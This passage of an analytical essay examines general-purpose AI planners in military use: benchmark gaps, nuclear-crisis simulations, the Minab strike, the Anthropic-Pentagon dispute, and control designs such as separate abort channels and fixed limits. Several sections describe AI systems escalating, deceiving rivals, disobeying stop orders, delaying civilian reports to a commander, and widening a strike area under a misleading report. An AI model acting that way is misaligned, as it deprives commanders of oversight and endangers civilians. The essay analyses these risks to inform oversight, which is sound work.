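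A military plan, such as one for holding a bridge, is also harder to check than code, which a programmer can test by running it. Models do worse on those of METR's newer tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America also reports. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

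General-purpose planning systems may be much less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which are therefore about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison may be too harsh, because some of the real tasks may have been impossible as set, an objection Naam addresses. Still, a staff officer's work seems closer to messy office tasks than to a coding benchmark, so METR's horizons probably overstate how well these systems would plan military operations.

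### Mistakes on easy questions

A system that can do hours of skilled work can still get simple questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

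The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants. They could get every family of questions right at least some of the time, so they lacked consistency. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

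Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. But the type of failure is relevant to weapons. A planner that counts how many of eight trucks in an aerial photograph have a red cross on the roof does much the same task as a model counting the mugs without steam.

Errors also accumulate over a plan. If each of 20 steps has a 97 percent chance of being right and nobody corrects the errors, the chance that the whole plan is right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. To finish a 100-step task half the time without corrections, a model would need to get each step right 99.3 percent of the time. Long software tasks are much easier because models can detect and repair some of their own mistakes, for instance by running a program and reading the error message, but a weapon cannot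 undo a strike on the wrong truck.

A narrow recogniser cannot identify everyday objects such as a mug, and it can fail badly on anything unlike its training images. Its advantage is a short list of target types, which lets engineers choose a suitable sensor and testers measure its error rates on those targets, though the rates may not hold in battle. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose planner, which handles anything a user might type or photograph.

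### Nuclear decisions by multiple choice

Experiments with simulated crises test how language models choose when the goal is political or military. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, describes the largest recent one. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In half of them, which concerned escalation, the model had to recommend one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

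Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of escalation answers. Threats were much more common, at between 8 and 22 percent. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which the models often referred to, rather than bias.

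The results on consistency are more relevant to the comparison with weapons. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of them, the same model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A radar seeker that matched the same clean signal on only three of five passes would be considered defective. The models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, which a user could reduce. But a consistent model can still give bad answers. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

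### Models as rival leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers through a whole crisis, in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words per leader per turn.

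The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 comes from two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear choice into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

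GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. It lost every game without a deadline, rarely using nuclear weapons, but it used them in every game with a deadline and won 75 percent of those. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which an accident made larger. A commander who had watched only the first 18 turns would have misjudged the model. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

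### What the simulations can predict

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. It chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games. Part of the difference arises because the first rate is per answer and the second is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each of 16 turns gives a 28 percent chance of at least one use per game. The rest most likely comes from the design of the experiments. Payne's models were playing a game that one side would win, against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation on a single situation with no later turns.

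So neither figure is a good estimate of what GPT-5.2 would recommend in a real crisis, because its behaviour depends too much on how somebody sets up the question. Models are also trained on many novels, games and strategy papers in which crises go nuclear, and they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. A model might also have detected that no real lives were at stake in either experiment.

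Jensen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. The answer options left out asking for more information or consulting allies, for example. When they repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and 39 percent in the other areas. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its findings apply only to the versions it tested, which newer models have since surpassed.

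A few earlier experiments included people. Payne recounts that in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In the same year, Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries, and all five showed some escalation, sometimes suddenly. Models have changed a lot since then, but the tendency to escalate has appeared under several experimental designs, so it is less likely to be the result of any one of them.

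Research on ordinary military planning tells us less about behaviour. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents turn a commander's intent into movements and attacks for a group of platforms. The plan is then tested against a simulated enemy, because language models invent facts and reason poorly about the effects of actions. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) judged strategic reasoning in wargames to be at an early stage, based on a model that is now old. *WARBENCH* (2026) objects that researchers mostly score such systems on tactical success. A planner that earns points for enemy casualties or captured ground may learn to favour attrition, and its score would not show whether its plans were legal.

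### Are the dangers different in kind?

People often say that narrow weapons are dangerous because they make mistakes, people misuse them and there can be so many of them, whereas a capable planner might also pursue a plan its operators never intended. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to distinguish the two, arguing that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another and that debates should name the system they are about.

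The claim about narrow weapons has exceptions. A narrow program that learns by trial and error can also find a strategy that nobody intended, as Heron's program did with its head-on attacks. It can even learn to avoid interruption without representing an operator. If engineers train a drone in simulation, reward it for hits, and sometimes abort an attack before it earns the reward, the drone may learn to dive early because that leaves less time for an abort. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this kind of problem in 2016. In their example, a robot learns to stay indoors because people keep interrupting its outdoor work when it rains. They showed that some learning methods avoid this bias and that engineers can modify others to do so.

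A narrow system's surprises stay small because it can take only a few kinds of action. The drone can dive early, but it can't write a misleading report, persuade the operator to leave the abort button alone or get another system to carry on in its place. Testers can find early dives by sending aborts at different moments and timing the response.

A general planner has no such short list. Suppose it is ordered to keep as many enemy radars as possible off the air, and it also writes the summaries its commander reads. Reports of civilians near the radars tend to make the commander pause the attacks, and each pause lowers the number of silent radars. A plan that delays those reports would score better than one that passes them on promptly. A search for effective plans can produce this result if it is wide enough to include the commander's reactions, even if the planner has no malice or wish to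 survive.

Payne's games provide some evidence that models can plan around what others believe. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. However, the game invited players to deceive their rivals, and no operator was trying to supervise them, so the results are much better evidence of this ability than of any inclination to use it against a commander. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes some experiments in which general models disobeyed instructions to stop or hold back, including simulations in which they launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

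This matters less if the planner only drafts plans for a careful officer to read, because the officer has a chance to reject a bad one. If the planner can send orders to weapons and control what the officer sees, a bad plan might be carried out without that check.

The ordinary dangers remain serious even though planners add another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, through AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities). A government whose drones keep attacking after it has agreed to a ceasefire has lost control in an important sense, although the drones are only following their profiles. Planners also make mistakes, obey people with bad intentions and are easy to copy in large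 numbers.

So the claim mostly holds about the kinds of danger, but it doesn't establish which danger is larger. Narrow weapons have a long record of killing the wrong people, while the evidence about unintended plans by general-purpose systems comes largely from simulations and tests.

### Don't swarms already plan?

For decades, military software has planned routes around air defences and assigned weapons to targets. One objection is that, if planning makes a system general, the distinction between fixed-mission weapons and general-purpose planning systems disappeared long ago.

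A small example with invented numbers shows what such a program does. Three drones can attack two targets. Target A is worth 10 points and target B is worth 6, and each drone has a 50 percent chance of destroying whatever it attacks. If n drones attack a target worth v, the expected value destroyed is

v × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Drones on A | Drones on B | Expected value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.75 |
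| 2 | 1 | 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 5.25 |

The program sends two drones to A and one to B because a third drone on A would add only 1.25 points, whereas it adds 3 on B. If each of 20 drones can be sent to one of 10 targets or held back, there are 11²⁰ possible allocations, or nearly 700 billion billion. Nobody can test them all, and the program may pick one that nobody expected.

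The objection is therefore right that a large swarm's plans can be closer to a general planner's than to a Harpy's in length and predictability. But in all of those allocations, each drone either attacks a listed target or waits. The program can't change target B's value to 12, propose a ceasefire or take into account the officer who might switch it off.

When a swarm sends a replacement drone after an operator has aborted an attack, the cause is a missing entry in a list, even though it looks like defiance. Engineers can fix this by adding the entry. If a general planner found a way round an abort, there might be no single line of code to correct.

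The boundary is harder to find when one system contains both kinds of software. In 2025 the robot company Figure described a humanoid robot with a language-based model that interprets the scene and instructions several times a second, and a smaller network that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Designers could combine a slow planner and a fast controller in a weapon too, so the planner's slow reactions are not a lasting barrier to using it there. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on language models suit battlefield management better than older military AI, because they can turn an instruction or an intention into a list of tasks and keep revising it until they reach the goal.

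For such a combination, asking which part sets the goals is more useful than classifying the whole. In the example, the allocation program treats the values of 10 and 6 as given. It would send the same two drones to A whether a commander or a language model had chosen those values.

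## What changes when a general-purpose planner directs the weapons?

If a language model writes the mission parameters, a commander can give an order in one sentence and have 20 drones acting on it minutes later. Each drone still carries out a fixed mission, but the model chooses the area and the target profile, which people used to do, and it may misread the order.

### One order, from sentence to parameters

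In this invented example, a commander says, "Keep the tank battalion off the bridge until six, and stay clear of the village." Speech recognition turns the order into text. The planner looks up where the battalion was last seen, decides how many drones to send, and writes a target profile, area, time limit and maximum number of attacks for each drone. The drones receive only those settings.

| The commander's words | What the planner writes | What can go wrong |
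|---|---|---|
| "the tank battalion" | Two types of tank, plus fuel lorries | Tanks need fuel, but civilian lorries look much the same |
| "off the bridge" | Destroy any match in a box of 5 by 10 km | The commander might have been content to block the road |
| "until six" | 18:00 | The commander meant six in the morning |
| "clear of the village" | No attacks within 300 metres of its centre | The outer houses are 600 metres from the centre |

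A human staff officer could make any of these mistakes too, but most would ask which six the commander meant, as would a well-designed planner.

The planner can also widen the limits later. If the drones find no tanks by four o'clock, it may extend the box by 2 km on every side, because that serves the purpose in the original sentence. The box would then measure 9 by 14 km, or 126 square kilometres instead of 50. In the earlier worked example, drones made two wrong engagements on average in a box of the original size, so they would make about five in the larger box if traffic were equally dense. A report that "the search near the bridge continues" would be accurate but would not reveal the change.

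Asking the planner to repeat the order in its own words is a poor check, because it can restate the order correctly even when the numbers are wrong. It's safer to show the commander the box on a map, the clock time and pictures of the listed vehicles, and to highlight anything that has changed since the last approval.

### Advice, planning and release

A language model can advise by suggesting targets for people to accept or reject. It can plan by assigning weapons and writing their parameters. It can also release force by sending the command that lets a weapon attack. If it releases force and no person has picked the targets, the planner and the weapons together count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if each drone attacks only what it is sent to attack.

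A general-purpose planner can easily go from planning to releasing weapons without anyone deciding that it should. If an officer approves a plan at midnight and the planner revises it ten times before dawn, the approval covers only the first version unless the officer reviews the revisions.

American programmes now cover all three. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 included a project called Agent Network, for AI agents that help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The same month, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group announced a $100 million prize contest for an "orchestrator", software that lets a person direct many drones in plain language. Bloomberg reported that the contest would begin with software and end with missions from "launch to termination".

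According to Bloomberg, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI entered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bid unsuccessfully. OpenAI's technology was part of another team's bid, but only for turning spoken commands into digital instructions. Even that step could produce every error in the table above.

### AI in the war with Iran

The best-documented use of AI in the Iran war is giving advice. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Palantir's Maven combines data from many sources in one program. Officers plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

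Claude was part of that system. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude's help, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before the war began on 28 February, but the order gave the military six months to phase them out. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" and says humans made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

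### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

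The accounts agree most that the military relied on an outdated record. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said US Central Command used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. But Semafor reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance.

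People also had warnings before the Minab school strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

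The link to AI is weaker, and is best considered separately for Maven and Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, and that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. The newsletter piece *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises this account, but its headline goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. In March, Semafor's sources had blamed people, not AI.

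Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed. Maven contains many programs, so a recommendation from Maven may not have come from a language model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, which is plausible but only his belief.

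The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent's source that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

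An outdated record could also have misled human planners using paper maps. AI most likely contributed through speed, since software that produces targets faster leaves people less time to check each one unless commanders add more people. Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel and had prepared some targets long before, so that average doesn't show how long people had to check each target. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) is right that the law requires all feasible precautions, and looking at a recent photograph of a fixed building was surely feasible.

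### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

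Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic's position was that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. (The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.)

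Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

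Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. A formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

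### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for the company on most claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought that openly insisting on contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors.

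The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that motive is irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

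On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

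At the start of December, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stood, but Lin's ruling had set aside the wider ban. MeriTalk described much the same split in April, with contractors barred from using Claude for Pentagon work but free to use it elsewhere, and Anthropic free to work with other agencies.

### The best case for each side

The Pentagon argues first that the government, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. The meaning of a phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" is also disputed, as attempts to define these weapons show, and a commander can't stop in mid-battle to argue about it. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.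 An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

The department has a technical argument too. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and nobody can fully inspect what the training has done. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

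Anthropic can answer that it refused openly and in advance, which gave the department time to buy elsewhere, and that it repeatedly offered to help with the switch. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails should be able to decline to sell it for a use where failure kills people. The company also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The black-box argument partly supports Anthropic, because a model too unpredictable to trust inside a military network is also too unpredictable to put in charge of weapons. The argument also applies to every other supplier, as the government conceded in California.

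The Pentagon has a strong case for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker case for punishing a company that refuses. Such a punishment also makes the next supplier less likely to mention a weakness in its model.

### What other laboratories agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction may rule out very little, since American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

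OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. This is an obstacle to putting a large model inside a drone, but not to the arrangement described here, in which a planner in a data centre sends parameters to drones that need no language model. Amodei, who had just lost his customer to OpenAI, called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in Lin's order.

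xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems, Axios reported in February. A supplier that agrees to such terms relies on the government's reading of the law, so the limits on autonomous weapons are then whatever Directive 3000.09 requires at the time.

### Who holds the off switch?

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any launched weapon that the link reaches and that accepts an abort | New orders from the planner to other operators' weapons |
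| Commander | The mission, by withdrawing authority and ordering a recall | A weapon that no command can reach |
| Military network staff | The planner's connection to its users and weapons | Weapons already flying on parameters they hold |
| Supplier | Future versions, and any service that it hosts itself | A copy that already runs on the military's own systems |

Much of the dispute was about the last row. Michael warned in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The evidence in California, which the government didn't rebut, was that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The company can't see the military's prompts, and its usage policy for the military is a contract it has no technical means of enforcing. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with the next version.

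That danger is harder to dismiss because, although the military and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. The majority in Washington noted that the military can't keep using old models "trapped in amber" for ever.

A supplier can also block a use without a switch, because training affects which requests a model refuses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A planner that refused a request mid-mission would leave its drones waiting for their next task at a moment no person had chosen.

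None of this stops a weapon in flight. The order to remove Claude allowed 180 days, while the munition in the earlier time budget was 40 seconds from its target. A Harpy launched by a planner would keep searching for radar signals even after every copy of the planner had been deleted. Switching off the planner could even block the operator's abort command, if that command travels through the same software.

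So the abort needs a channel that works without the planner. The weapons also need a default for when the planner stops sending commands, such as circling without carrying out new attacks. Giving them permissions to attack that expire would help, but only if a person or a separate program renews them, because a faulty planner can keep renewing the permissions of its own weapons.

Giving the supplier a switch too, as a last safeguard against misuse, would create a target for hackers and a means of pressure in wartime, and a company far from the battlefield would rarely know enough to use it well. The presidential order of June 2026 forbids such switches. The order seems right on this point, provided someone in the armed forces but outside the attacking unit can disconnect the planner.

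### A planner inside fixed limits

In one proposal, the planner can suggest any task, and a small separate program decides what is allowed. The commander enters the area, the time window, the permitted types of target and the maximum number of engagements directly into this program. The planner can narrow these limits, but only a person can widen them. The program forwards proposed tasks that fall within the limits and rejects the rest. A copy on each weapon repeats the check before an attack, using the weapon's own clock and position.

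The attraction is that testers can check the program at every boundary, because it makes only four or five comparisons, whereas they can't try every plan that a language model might produce. They also needn't repeat those tests whenever a supplier delivers a new model. In the bridge example, the planner could still propose the box of 126 square kilometres, but the program would reject it, and the expected number of wrong engagements would stay at two instead of rising to five. Because each weapon carries the limits, they also hold if the link fails or somebody switches the planner off.

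The remaining two wrong engagements result from recogniser errors. The program can check that the recogniser has reported a tank, but not that the object is one. It also cannot judge proportionality. A planner could stay within every limit and still choose, out of ten permitted tanks, the one parked beside a crowded shelter.

The planner can also request wider limits, and people may agree too readily. If an officer grants one bad request in 20, the chance of granting at least one of ten bad requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A daily cap on requests would help, as would sending them to an officer who isn't waiting for the mission to succeed. The planner must have no way to edit the program, and the commander should have other sources of information when setting the limits.

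Fixed limits would probably not have stopped the Minab strike. The military believed the school site was a naval base, so the site would have been inside the permitted area and on the list of permitted targets, and the strike would have taken place within the permitted hours. A separate list of protected places would have stopped the strike only if somebody had put the school on it. The missile appears to have been a Tomahawk, which operators can redirect in flight, but people who believed the target was a naval base had no reason to redirect it.

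Catching that kind of error takes information from outside the targeting database. Some experts suggest automatically comparing the database with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person for review (The Decoder). By September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automatic check could well have found the school, but it would have to use recent pictures and maps, because a second program reading the same old record would repeat the error.
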